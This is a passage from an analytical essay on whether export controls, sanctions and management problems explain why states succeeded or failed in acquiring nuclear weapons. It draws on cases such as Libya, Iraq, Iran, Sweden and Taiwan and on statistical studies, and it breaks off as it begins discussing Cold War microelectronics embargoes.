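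Albright said that most of the people involved were motivated by profit and that few were ever punished. Export controls had made centrifuge parts very profitable to sell. The network connected these sellers with buyers whose motives were political, so a state such as Libya, which no ally would supply, could get technology that previously only a friendly government could provide. Kroenig, whose own research is about help from states, accepted that the network had changed this.

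How far Pakistan's government took part is still disputed. The government has denied authorising the sales, while Khan has said both that he had authority and that his network acted without his active participation. Judging from the evidence, Albright thinks people above Khan supported the transfers to North Korea, but not those to Libya or most of those to Iran. That would fit the barter of missiles for centrifuge technology that Braun and Chyba reconstructed, since Pakistan's armed forces could use North Korean missiles but would not have benefited from Libya's payments to Khan.

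Brokers would need more than good pay to repeat this. The network sold technology that a state had already spent years and a great deal of money developing, and the network's leader ran that state's enrichment laboratory with very little oversight. Albright considers networks of this kind hard to organise and therefore rare. They also take a long time to detect. This one operated until 2003, by which time its customers had been able to buy from it for well over a decade.

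Private sellers also had less reason than allies to keep helping after delivery, because they had already been paid, and buyers suffered for it. China wanted Pakistan to have a bomb, so it had a reason to keep helping until the bomb worked.

### Libya

Libya's project lasted the longest of the ended projects on Hymans's list. According to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*, France blocked an early sale, and a foreign expert later worked in Libya until 1992 without producing a working centrifuge. The purchase from Khan then seemed to solve the whole problem, but Hymans recounts in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that the project made almost no headway, and that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) who came to remove the equipment found much of it still in its packing cases. An American commission on intelligence concluded that a state able to buy parts may be unable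 to assemble them.

In October 2003 the United States and its allies intercepted a ship carrying more centrifuge parts to Libya. On 19 December Libya renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in a joint statement with Britain and the United States. Hart and Kile write in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* that Libya also agreed to keep only missiles with a range of 300 kilometres or less. British and American teams dismantled the nuclear equipment the following year.

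Export controls did not stop Libya from buying a centrifuge plant. They may have delayed the purchase, since Libya had to wait until the 1990s for a seller. They may also have made the plant less useful, because Khan's brokers could ship machines much more easily than they could lend a team of engineers for five years. Nobody can prove either effect. Libya gave up the programme in a political bargain, and both sanctions and the interception of a shipment played a part in that.

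Libya's government had plenty of money, sought nuclear weapons for 33 years and obtained controlled equipment, but it never produced a weapon. Qaddafi may not have wanted the bomb very much. Libya left a centrifuge plant in its crates, and its measurable incentive was weaker than Pakistan's. But inferring a weak incentive from the failure itself would make this explanation impossible to refute.

### Iraq

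Israel's air raid of June 1981 led Iraq to start its secret project. Hymans argues that the half-built reactor Israel destroyed was no real threat, and that because of the raid, Iraq's scientists responded enthusiastically when Saddam Hussein ordered them to build a bomb.

Iraq put much of its effort into separating uranium with large magnets, a method that the Manhattan Project had used for the Hiroshima bomb and that the United States had later given up as too expensive. The old method suited Iraq because its own industry could make much of the equipment, whereas modern technology was hard to buy. Iraq also worked on centrifuges, relying heavily on foreign firms and advisers, and so combined domestic production with diversion.

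Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced very small amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector whom Hymans quotes, thought the effort was probably among the most expensive industrial undertakings in history for the amount of material it produced.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to build a single bomb within months, using a small amount of highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied years earlier for peaceful use. The programme ran into technical problems and made almost no progress. According to exportcontrols.info, inspectors learned of it only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of military industry, defected in August 1995. The IAEA and Western intelligence services had also failed to grasp the size of Iraq's main nuclear project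 before the Gulf War of 1991.

War and the inspections that followed ended the project, so its failure can be explained in more than one way. Hymans believes that bad management had already ruined it. He argues that Saddam had more or less given up on his nuclear scientists, since he invaded Kuwait without waiting for a bomb and made the top staff stay in their buildings as human shields when the American air raids began. The crash programme fits this argument badly because it shows that Saddam still wanted a bomb, though he may well have lost faith in the people who were supposed to produce it.

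Iraq's programme lasted nine years, half the time Pakistan needed, and Pakistan had no bomb after nine years either, in 1981. Iraq would probably have taken longer than Pakistan, because it had no equivalent of China's help and its results by 1991 were poor, but it is much less certain that it would have failed altogether.

### Iran

Among states that did not get a bomb, Iran is the best evidence for scepticism about controls. It bought some centrifuge technology from Khan's network, learned to make the machines itself, and kept the work secret until 2002. It then went on enriching uranium in defiance of the UN Security Council. By 2014 it had about 19,000 centrifuges, according to *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* by Jenkins, a former British ambassador. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* reports that in early 2025 newer models outnumbered those of the original design among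 the centrifuges operating at declared sites, and that the knowledge behind the newer models cannot be reversed.

Iran's progress was slow. Forty years passed between the decision that Hymans dates to 1985 and the strikes of 2025, and in January 2013 Israeli intelligence was still pushing back its estimate of when Iran could have a bomb. Sanctions, sabotage and the killing of Iranian scientists probably all contributed to the delay. Hymans suspects that many of Iran's best scientists did not want to build a bomb for the clerics who ruled them, though he calls the evidence circumstantial.

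Iran also chose part of the delay. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing a weapon in 2003. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, and it began to break them in 2019, the year after the United States left the agreement. A delay measured from 1985 therefore includes years when Iran was building up the means to make a bomb but holding back from making one. The IAEA estimated that in June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, most of the way to weapons grade, and by then export controls were no longer what kept it from making a bomb.

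Military force disabled Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025 and again in 2026, according to *Nuclear Proliferation Case Studies*, a survey by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. The attackers' return in 2026 suggests that they did not regard the first round as final. They could destroy halls and machines, but Iranian engineers still know how to build centrifuges, partly because Iran spent years making parts it could not import. Hymans warned in 2013 that an attack would bring reluctant scientists over to the government's side, as the 1981 raid had done in Iraq. He reported that many students at Iran's leading universities had switched to nuclear subjects after the killing of one young chemical engineer. It is too early to tell whether the strikes have had the same effect.

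### Kemp's argument that nearly any state can build a centrifuge

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that cases such as Iran should surprise nobody. He wrote that nearly all states can build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. The technology has not changed, while ordinary industry has improved nearly everywhere. Kemp dated the change to the 1970s and 1980s, and concluded that governments should rely less on restricting technology and more on changing what states want.

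His evidence is mainly historical. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. His abstract refers to twenty countries, which fits if one country had two programmes. Nextgov's *Expert* reports his finding that fourteen countries got centrifuges with minimal people and technical resources, at a level many or most developing countries could now match. Jenkins writes that thirteen of the twenty states got them without outside help.

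Kemp also drew on secret American and British studies. According to his account, as the National Security Archive relates it, a team of no more than fifteen people at Union Carbide mastered the technology in fifteen months in an American test around 1960. The company's engineers concluded that a small secret plant would generally not be too difficult to build. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), which published their report, adds that building such a plant still meant solving complex technical problems. Kemp estimated that in 2014 a plant able to supply one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million.

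Iraq spent about fifty times that sum and never produced enough fissile material for a bomb. The gap shows how much Kemp's figure depends on a competent team that makes few mistakes. Union Carbide's fifteen people worked for a company that already ran enrichment plants and could draw on the best-equipped industry in the world. Many of the programmes in his sample belonged to rich countries such as Sweden and Italy. His sample also consists of countries that made progress. In an earlier article, which *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012) quotes, he counted at least twenty that had "built or acquired" the technology. A country that tried for a few years and quietly stopped would be easy to miss.

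If nearly any state can build a centrifuge unaided, it is also odd that Pakistan, Iran and Libya all paid smugglers. They may have thought buying would be faster, or they may have doubted they could do it alone. In the first case, a control that blocks purchases delays their programmes, and in the second it might end them.

Kemp accepts that controls hinder the spread of more advanced centrifuges and of other ways of making fissile material. According to Jenkins, he also accepts that controls make the basic route harder, because a state has to develop the machines itself and spend time finding out why they break. Kemp allows for one or two exceptions to his rule, Libya and possibly Iraq, where domestic politics, bureaucracy and culture seem to have been the obstacle. He thinks such obstacles will matter in a small subset of future cases.

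### Hymans on management

Hymans thinks those exceptions are closer to the rule. He set out to explain why building a bomb seemed to get harder as the technology aged. All seven dedicated weapons projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began between 1970 and 2010, three had succeeded by the time he wrote, in about 17 years on average. In the book he contrasts this record with a claim by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American programme, that a well-industrialised and determined country could have a bomb in under three years. They wrote that poorer countries might need a little longer, but that "national will counts for a great deal". Pakistan and North Korea, two of their examples of poorer countries, took 18 and 29 years.

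The evidence for a fall in the success rate is fairly strong. Ten of sixteen projects succeeded, excluding Iran's as unfinished. If those ten successes had been distributed at random, all seven early projects would have succeeded only about once in 95 tries. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because Hymans could see the data when he chose 1970 as the dividing line. The evidence for an increase in duration is much weaker. It depends on three projects, which took five, 18 and 29 years. South Africa's took five years, less than most of the early projects, and without North Korea the average falls from about 17 years to eleven and a half.

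Hymans's count of failures also includes projects that were bombed or called off, and we cannot tell from these whether the engineers would have failed. War stopped Iraq's project, and an Israeli air strike destroyed the reactor at the centre of Syria's suspected one. South Korea and Brazil gave up for reasons that were at least partly political. Hymans describes all such lists as quite unreliable, though he says the others show the same trends.

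He explains this by how leaders treat their experts. Strong institutions deter politicians from interfering in technical work, so scientists control their own tasks and stay committed to them. He says this was true even of Stalin's bomb project. Where one man rules through personal favour, nothing prevents him from interfering. Such a ruler sets impossible deadlines, promotes flatterers and turns teams against each other, and good scientists leave or stop reporting bad news.

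China looks like a counter-example, since it was poor and in turmoil but still tested a bomb nine years after it began. Hymans answers that the general in charge, Nie Rongzhen, protected his scientists from Mao and finished three years ahead of schedule. If Nie had been merely competent, the Cultural Revolution would have sent the scientists to pig farms before they finished, as it did those working on China's nuclear submarine. But Kroenig notes that the Soviet Union also gave China designs and key parts for plants to enrich uranium and separate plutonium between 1958 and 1960. Hymans would say that only a well-run programme could use such help. We can't tell from this case how much Nie's management and Soviet help each contributed.

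Hymans argues that in personally ruled states, the more the leader wants the bomb, the more he interferes and the worse the project does. If so, a stronger incentive would make such a state more likely to try to build a bomb but less likely to succeed. Hymans supports this with cases, not measurements, and Stalin's project succeeded even though he wanted the bomb as badly as anyone. Still, the argument seriously challenges the assumption that determination always improves a state's chances.

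Hymans gives export controls and inspections little credit for the slowdown, mainly because of their timing. He writes that everyone agrees they were quite feeble until the early 1990s, and by then projects had been going badly for two decades. This is a good argument against crediting the formal system, but a weaker one against crediting what individual governments did outside it, such as the American pressure that closed off Pakistan's supply of plutonium technology or the French refusal to let a sale to Libya go through.

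### Whether controls make bad management costlier

Even if Hymans is mostly right about management, controls may still matter, because their effect may depend on how well a programme is run. Suppose that an enrichment plant poses twenty engineering problems, and that foreign suppliers could solve fifteen of them. A well-run team needs two months for each problem it must solve itself, and a badly run team needs eight. Working on one problem at a time, the well-run team would need 30 months to solve those fifteen without suppliers, and the badly run team would need 120. The numbers are invented, and real teams work on several problems at once.

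| | Free to buy: 5 problems left | Purchases blocked: 20 problems left | Delay from the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run team | 10 months | 40 months | 2.5 years |
| Badly run team | 40 months | 160 months | 10 years |

The same control sets the badly run team back four times as much. Kemp accepts the principle, and told MIT News that technology barriers can aggravate a state's internal limitations. He and Hymans disagree about how many states this describes. Kemp considers all the countries that could build a centrifuge, most of which are reasonably well governed and don't want a bomb. Hymans considers the countries that do want one, and thinks few well-governed states still do. The second group is the relevant one for judging controls, since it matters very little that a control would not have stopped Sweden.

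Iraq fits the reply best. Its managers made poor decisions, and the difficulty of buying openly left them dependent on suppliers whom Hymans calls unreliable and exploitative. A buyer on a black market cannot easily check a supplier's references or sue. Hymans notes that governments seeking the bomb also attract con men, cranks and spies, and that badly run governments often cannot tell them from real experts. Argentina had made this mistake earlier, though export controls were not to blame. President Juan Perón gave Ronald Richter, a little-known Austrian physicist, a secret island laboratory to produce controlled nuclear fusion, then announced to the world that Richter had succeeded, when Richter had misread his own experiment.

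Libya shows the limits of the reply. In the table's terms, it bought solutions to fifteen problems but could not solve the other five. When a programme is managed that badly, controls on purchases add little because it would fail anyway.

It is unclear whether controls on knowledge hinder nuclear programmes or help them overall. Khan learned about centrifuges in the Netherlands because a Western laboratory hired him, and tighter security there might have delayed Pakistan by years. Yugoslavia's experience suggests that openness can also hurt a programme. Its scientists trained in leading Western laboratories from the early 1950s, and thousands of scientists and engineers later moved abroad for better careers, including some whom Marshal Tito had counted on to build a bomb. He ordered one in 1974, but the project failed. Hymans concludes that openness weakens such programmes more than it helps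 them. However, one recruit like Khan can help a programme more than the loss of many emigrants hurts it, and nobody has measured both effects.

Controls can also improve a programme that is capable enough to survive them. A state that cannot import a part has to train people to make it, and if it succeeds, it no longer needs the supplier. Pakistan could make its own basic centrifuge parts by the 1990s and Iran by the 2010s, so refusing to sell them those parts could then do little to slow them down.

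## Why have most states that could build nuclear weapons not done so?

Pakistan, Iraq, Libya and Iran all tried to get the bomb, so these cases cannot show how often a state with the means and a motive chooses not to try. Sweden, Japan and West Germany had reactors, skilled engineers and powerful potential enemies nearby, and none of them built a weapon. Anyone who thinks a strong incentive is enough to make a state try has to explain such cases.

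### How many states tried

The political scientist Christopher Way's dataset sorts states by how far they went towards building nuclear weapons. It classes a state as having explored them if it seriously considered building them, and as having pursued them if it took an important further step, such as a cabinet-level decision or the development of technology with no other use. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller (2017) compared this dataset with the spread of nuclear power. He counted a country as having a nuclear energy programme if it was building or running a reactor to generate electricity.

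The table gives the results up to 2009. It adds the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to Miller's count of pursuers, which begins in 1954, after all three had the bomb.

| How far states went | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired nuclear weapons | 10 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Pursued them without success | 10 | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Syria, Taiwan |
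| Had nuclear energy and only explored weapons | 4 | Romania, Sweden, Switzerland, Yugoslavia |
| Had nuclear energy and did neither | 24 | Including Canada, Finland, Italy, Japan, Spain and West Germany |

The count of 28 countries in the last two rows somewhat overstates restraint, because seven of them inherited their reactors when they became independent and four never finished building one. The other 17 built and ran power reactors without pursuing the bomb.

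Having a power reactor is also a loose measure of a state's ability to build weapons, because the state still needs a plant to separate the plutonium. A stricter measure is whether it has ever had a plant that enriches uranium or separates plutonium. Miller cites data by Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach in which 21 countries developed such plants without acquiring weapons, and he names the 15 that also had nuclear energy programmes. Five of the 15 pursued the bomb at some point. The other ten never did: Belgium, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Romania, Sweden, West Germany and Yugoslavia. So the states that had this technology but never pursued the bomb are at least as numerous as those that acquired the bomb. Some of their plants may have been too small to supply a weapon quickly. But if Kemp is right that nearly any state can build a basic centrifuge, many more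 capable states have held back.

Researchers disagree about individual cases. Hymans counts Yugoslavia as a failed attempt, while Way thinks it only explored the idea. Scholars still argue over whether Argentina ever meant to build a bomb. Way codes both Australia and Egypt as seeking one in 1966, but American intelligence concluded that year that neither was. Reclassifying these countries would change the totals by a few but would still leave a long list of capable states that did not try.

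### Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan

Sweden lay close to the Soviet Union and had no alliance with a nuclear power. In the late 1940s it set up a nuclear energy programme that was also meant to lay the foundation for a bomb. According to Miller, the plan was to generate electricity and obtain plutonium for weapons as a by-product.

By the early 1960s this plan was in trouble. Sweden's reactors used heavy water from the United States, and making weapons with it would have violated the spirit of the two countries' nuclear agreement. Sweden also needed a plant to separate the plutonium, and its civilian programme was too small to justify one economically before 1975. Officials in the energy programme worked out that reactors using enriched uranium and ordinary water would be cheaper. Such reactors produce plutonium less suited to weapons, and their fuel would have to come from the United States,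 which would require inspections.

In 1960 the United States adopted a policy of discouraging Sweden from building a bomb, and it kept enriched uranium cheap to draw countries towards reactors that used it. It therefore gained influence over Sweden by selling an input that a conventional control would have withheld. The historian Thomas Jonter, whom Miller quotes, concludes that Sweden unintentionally became dependent on American technology, which gave the United States a way to dissuade it. Miller calls this a significant factor but not the only one. In Way's terms, Sweden never got beyond exploring nuclear weapons.

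South Korea and Taiwan went further and began weapons programmes. North Korea had invaded the South in 1950, and by the early 1970s the United States was withdrawing some of its troops from South Korea. Taiwan also had reason to doubt American protection, and it faced China, which claims the island and had tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. Both governments started building power reactors shortly after their weapons programmes began, and both tried to import plants for separating plutonium, ostensibly for civilian use. The United States blocked these exports or tightened the safeguards on them.

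The United States also threatened to withdraw its protection, its aid and its nuclear supplies. Losing an ally's protection would give a state more reason to want a bomb, but would also leave it exposed during the years it needed to build one. The threat to cut off nuclear supplies was powerful because Taiwan and South Korea had both turned to nuclear energy to reduce their dependence on imported oil. Taiwan imported more than 80 per cent of its energy. At a meeting in 1977, most of the officials present said that Taiwan had to accept American demands because nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Canada threatened to stop South Korea from acquiring power reactors unless South Korea gave up its separation plant. The political scientist Etel Solingen thinks South Korea's economy might have stalled without American equipment and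 fuel for its first nuclear plant. By Miller's account, both governments gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

He calls these easy cases for his argument because all the countries were friendly with the United States and likely to respond to its pressure. South Korea and Taiwan support the view that a frightened state will try to build nuclear weapons, since both did, but they contradict the view that it will carry on whatever the consequences. Sweden is better evidence against the first view, though a sceptic could say that it came close.

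In these cases, the effects of supply-side controls can't be separated from those of demand-side measures. If South Korea had been able to buy a separation plant in 1975, it might have had plutonium before Washington's threats took effect. It could also have tried to build a plant itself if Washington had blocked the sale without making threats. The two measures probably worked better together than either would have alone.

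### Threats that stop programmes before they start

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of sanctions deters governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Leaders consider the risk before they begin, and those with much to lose decide against it, so sanctions are imposed only on the governments that care least about them. Sanctions have a poor reputation because of cases such as North Korea, which got the bomb despite them, and Pakistan, which had one by about 1990 despite American sanctions in the late 1970s. Miller considers this record misleading because it leaves out the governments that never started.

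The distortion could be large. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that twenty governments would start a weapons programme if nobody threatened them with sanctions, and that a credible threat deters fifteen. The other five start anyway and face sanctions, and one of them then gives up. An observer who looks only at sanctioned states sees one success in five, or 20 per cent. But the policy has stopped sixteen of the twenty programmes, or 80 per cent.

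According to Miller, the threat of American sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote them into law. He used a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that sanctions since the late 1970s had not stopped programmes already under way, but had deterred states from starting new ones. States were more vulnerable the more they relied on the United States for trade and security. South Korea and Taiwan had already started programmes, but they fit this pattern because they had begun before the threat was credible.

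The timing also fits this explanation. According to Brown University's profile of Nicholas Miller, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a few, including Iraq, Iran and Syria, have done so since. But other changes in the same decades could also explain the decline. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970, and many of the governments that most wanted the bomb had already begun programmes.

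Reliance on the United States is also an ambiguous measure. A state that depends on American troops has a lot to lose from American sanctions, but it also has less need of a bomb because the United States already protects it. Both would make it less likely to start a programme, and it is hard to tell from a correlation between dependence and restraint how much each contributed. Still, in an ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book, Julia MacDonald called his account of sanctions since the mid-1970s convincing and said it was supported by significant evidence.

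If he is right, the threat of sanctions has also changed which states try to build nuclear weapons, deterring those with close ties to the West and leaving mainly isolated, inward-looking governments. This could partly explain Hymans's finding that later programmes went badly. South Korea and Taiwan, which dropped out, would probably have run a weapons project better than Libya did.

The threat of sanctions also has to come with a credible promise to lift them if the state stops its weapons program. South Africa faced sanctions from the mid-1970s, but its leaders believed that giving up the bomb would not end them, because they were also a response to apartheid. The United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it wanted their cooperation on other matters, which gave them little reason to stop their weapons programs. Miller (2019) recommended that governments give prompt and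 meaningful sanctions relief once a state agrees to a bargain, and that they put nuclear matters ahead of other disputes.

### Civil nuclear energy

Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. These programmes train physicists and engineers, produce plutonium, and give governments a peaceful excuse for buying sensitive equipment, so many experts have feared since the 1940s that power reactors would spread nuclear weapons.

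He examined the years from 1954 to 2000, treating each country in each year as one observation. Countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 per cent chance a year of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.20 per cent for other countries. When he counted only reactors in operation, the chance was lower with a reactor (0.17 per cent) than without one (0.25 per cent). Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual level.

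Rich industrial countries are more likely both to build reactors and to be able to build bombs, so Miller also ran nine statistical models, most of which controlled for wealth and industry or for political factors such as rivalries and alliances. Nuclear energy was associated with a lower chance of pursuing weapons in seven of the nine, but its effect was not clearly different from zero in any of them. In one model that controlled for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 40 per cent higher in countries with nuclear energy, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

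These estimates rest on very few events. Miller's percentages come from four weapons programs started in 780 country-years with nuclear energy and eleven in 5,418 without. One more start in the first group would have raised its rate by a quarter. He accepts that a test with so few events could miss a real effect, but points out that most of his estimates were small and negative, whereas the usual fear is that nuclear energy makes weapons programs much more likely.

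He argues that energy programmes make weapons easier to build but also easier to detect and more expensive to pursue. Most power reactors need enriched fuel from abroad. Only twelve countries make fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, while 31 run nuclear energy programmes, so a cut in supplies could be very costly.

The evidence on detection comes from 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount coded each assessment by whether it judged the country's progress correctly. The assessments underestimated 15 per cent of programmes in countries with nuclear energy and 52 per cent elsewhere. But 48 per cent of assessments of countries with nuclear energy were overestimates, compared with 15 per cent elsewhere, so a power reactor seems to have made analysts more suspicious, not more accurate. The sample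 may be biased because governments choose what to declassify.

Countries with nuclear energy also faced American sanctions more often while they pursued weapons, in 29 per cent of country-years compared with 9 per cent for pursuers without it. But four of the nine pursuers with energy programmes got the bomb: France, India, Pakistan and South Africa. France benefited from starting early. It built reactors that served both energy and weapons purposes, and the United States did not threaten it with sanctions.

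Three of the eight pursuers without nuclear energy programmes also succeeded, a rate of 38 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for those with programmes. Miller put North Korea in the group without nuclear energy because it never had a working power reactor, although an international consortium briefly worked on building one there. If North Korea is moved to the other group, the rates become 29 per cent without programmes and 50 per cent with them. The difference is weak evidence for either side because it depends so much on one country.

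### Industry, rivals and foreign help

Other researchers have looked for the characteristics that make a state likely to get the bomb. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, studied which states acquired nuclear weapons, and Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, studied which states possessed them. According to Kroenig's summary of their results, richer and more industrialised states were more likely to become nuclear powers, as were states in threatening surroundings. Jo and Gartzke also measured each state's capacity to build a bomb by counting assets such as uranium deposits, metallurgists, nuclear engineers and the ability to make nitric acid, and found that states with more of these assets were more likely to go nuclear.

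Neither study included help from abroad, which Kroenig added. His data covered 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 (5,901 country-years), and nine of them acquired the bomb in that period. He used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the chance that a state without the bomb gets it in a given year. The table shows these multiples, converted from the coefficients in his full model. The range beside each one shows roughly which values fit the data.

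| Factor | Multiplies the yearly chance by | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Industry above a set threshold | 31 | 14 to 66 |
| A long-running rivalry with another state | 11 | 0.7 to 158 |
| Sensitive nuclear help from another state | 8 | 2.3 to 28 |
| Alliance with a nuclear power | 0.17 | 0.02 to 1.3 |

Kroenig concluded that a state's capabilities matter more than its motives, and that scholars should pay less attention to motives. His results support only part of this. Industry has a large and fairly precise effect. But the estimate for rivalry, the main sign of a motive, is larger than the one for foreign help, and too imprecise to establish which of the two matters more.

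The multiples apply to a very small starting chance. Nine acquisitions in 5,901 country-years is about 0.15 per cent a year. At eight times that rate, a state would have roughly a one in five chance of having the bomb after twenty years. Of the twelve states that received sensitive help, three (China, Israel and Pakistan) had acquired weapons by 2000, and North Korea became the fourth in 2006. Japan received French help with separating plutonium from 1971 and, in Way's codings, never even explored a weapon.

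Israel and Egypt illustrate how much foreign help can matter. In 1958 Israel had a small research reactor and an atomic energy commission. France then built it a large reactor and a plant to separate plutonium, gave it a weapon design and trained its scientists. Israel assembled its first bomb in 1967. Egypt, its main enemy at the time, asked the Soviet Union and then China for comparable help in the 1960s, but both refused, and Egypt still has no bomb. Egypt's motive was arguably as strong as Israel's until the two made peace in 1979. But Israel also had a better scientific base, and a comparison of two countries is too little to establish a general rule. Egypt also received some French help with plutonium separation from 1980, according to Kroenig's data.

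Whether a state receives help depends largely on the supplier. Kroenig's study found that three conditions, rather than economic motives, explained who helped whom. A state is more likely to share sensitive technology when it is weak relative to the recipient, when the two have a common enemy, and when the superpowers cannot easily pressure it. Soviet help to China in the late 1950s, for example, came partly from fear of an American attack on China. A recipient's desperation does little to create these conditions.

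Studies of civilian nuclear help have produced more contradictory results. Fuhrmann found that states with more agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found the same for states that received technical aid from the IAEA on making or reprocessing nuclear fuel. But Kroenig found that states that received foreign help with building reactors were less likely to acquire weapons in every model, though the association was not always statistically significant.

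Part of the disagreement comes from what each researcher counted. Fuhrmann included agreements that never led to a reactor. Miller lists 24 countries that signed agreements on nuclear power but had not begun to build a power reactor by 2003. Five of them, Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, pursued weapons. If they signed before pursuing weapons, they strengthen the link between civilian help and weapons in Fuhrmann's data. Miller's data counts them as pursuers without nuclear energy. Miller adds that an energy programme attracts more scrutiny than an agreement, and that losing a programme hurts a country more than losing an agreement.

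### What so few cases can support

All these studies are attempts to explain a very small number of events. Kroenig's finding held when he removed China, Israel or Pakistan from the data one at a time. When he removed any two, the effect of foreign help was no longer statistically significant. He did not find this surprising, since it leaves only one state that received help and then got the bomb, but it means the finding depends largely on three cases.

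With so few events, researchers can also find patterns that aren't real. Someone who tests a hundred unrelated factors at the usual threshold will find about five that look significant by chance. Miller, citing a 2016 article in which Mark Bell examined the usual explanations for the spread of nuclear weapons, writes that statistical studies have identified more than thirty apparently significant predictors. Only ten states have acquired the bomb, which is too few to establish that many independent causes. A formula that fits those ten cases may also predict the next one badly.

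States also ask for help because they already want weapons. If Pakistan's government decided to build a bomb and then looked for suppliers, the decision may have caused both the help and the bomb. Kroenig tried to account for this by comparing states that received help with similar states that did not, matching them on wealth, industry, rivalries and other characteristics. The estimated effect grew to an increase of more than 1,200 per cent. But he could not match states on how much their governments wanted the bomb, because no measure of that exists.

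His test on the 18 states that had weapons programmes is a more useful check, since all of them wanted the bomb at least somewhat. Among these states, help multiplied the yearly chance of success by about 4.4, down from 8. The drop would be consistent with part of the original effect coming from the desire for weapons and part from the help itself, but the range is wide, from 1.1 to 17, so the split is uncertain.

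Brown and Kaplow's result has the same weakness. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask the IAEA for advice on nuclear fuel. The aid might then be a result of the government's intentions, and refusing it might change very little.

### Whether restrained states simply didn't want the bomb enough

A sceptic of controls can accept all of this and still argue that states such as Sweden held back because their incentive was too weak, and that a state whose survival depended on the bomb would have tried to build it.

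Any particular state that did not try to build nuclear weapons may have had only a weak incentive to do so. But if the only evidence of a weak incentive is that the state did not try, the claim is true by definition and cannot be used to predict what another state will do.

West Germany shows how easily researchers infer a state's motives from its behaviour. Way codes it as never having explored nuclear weapons, but Miller lists Germany, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Sweden among the countries that arguably would have acquired them without American intelligence and sanctions. If Miller is right, a government that wanted the bomb but gave in early to pressure looks in the data like one that never wanted it.

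Kroenig's measure of rivalry avoids this circular reasoning because it doesn't depend on what a state did about nuclear weapons. In his data, states that had received no sensitive help were in a long-running rivalry in 27 per cent of country-years, or about 1,500 country-years. Miller's figures include 15 starts of weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000. Even if states in a rivalry started all 15, that would be at most about one start per hundred country-years of rivalry. Rivalry alone is therefore not enough to make most states try to build nuclear weapons.

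The sceptic can fairly answer that many rivalries don't threaten a state's survival, and that many of these states had strong allies. A better test would select states with a much more powerful enemy and no dependable protector. Such states tried to build nuclear weapons fairly often. Pakistan tried after its defeat by India, and South Korea and Taiwan tried when they doubted the United States. But Sweden only explored a weapon, and Finland did not even do that, although both had nuclear energy programmes and lay close to the Soviet Union without an American guarantee. The test also needs an independent measure of whether a protector is dependable, such as a treaty or the number of troops stationed in the country. Otherwise, a sceptic could explain any outcome by deciding afterwards whether the state had trusted its ally.

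Some sceptics might instead define incentive as the expected benefits minus the expected costs, including sanctions. By that definition, the United States made South Korea's incentive too weak in the late 1970s to lead it to build nuclear weapons. This version of the argument is close to the cost-benefit rule set out earlier, and it may well be correct. But it gives no reason to doubt controls or sanctions, since both work by changing the expected costs.

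Taiwan in the 1970s had a much stronger security reason to want nuclear weapons than Libya did. It faced a far larger, nuclear-armed state that claimed its territory, yet it gave up its programme within about a decade. Libya kept trying for 33 years, although no neighbour threatened to destroy it. The United States supplied the fuel for Taiwan's reactors and much of its defence, and had no comparable leverage over Libya.

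## Have embargoes on microelectronics held against states that needed them for weapons?

A state can stop buying uranium once it has enough for its bombs, but a state that needs microchips has to keep buying them because every missile it fires uses some up and its rivals' chips keep improving. The Soviet Union during the Cold War and Russia since 2022 both depended on electronics and machines that hostile governments refused to sell them. Both had a strong military motive to get them, since the Soviet Union faced an alliance with better electronics and Russia was fighting a large war.

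Neither embargo kept the goods out. The Soviet Union remained years behind in microelectronics, while Russia raised its output of missiles and drones more than Western governments had expected.

### How the Soviet Union got Western technology

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee (CoCom) to agree on goods that no member would sell to communist countries. By 1985 its members were Japan and fourteen of the NATO states. CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish a member that ignored its decisions.

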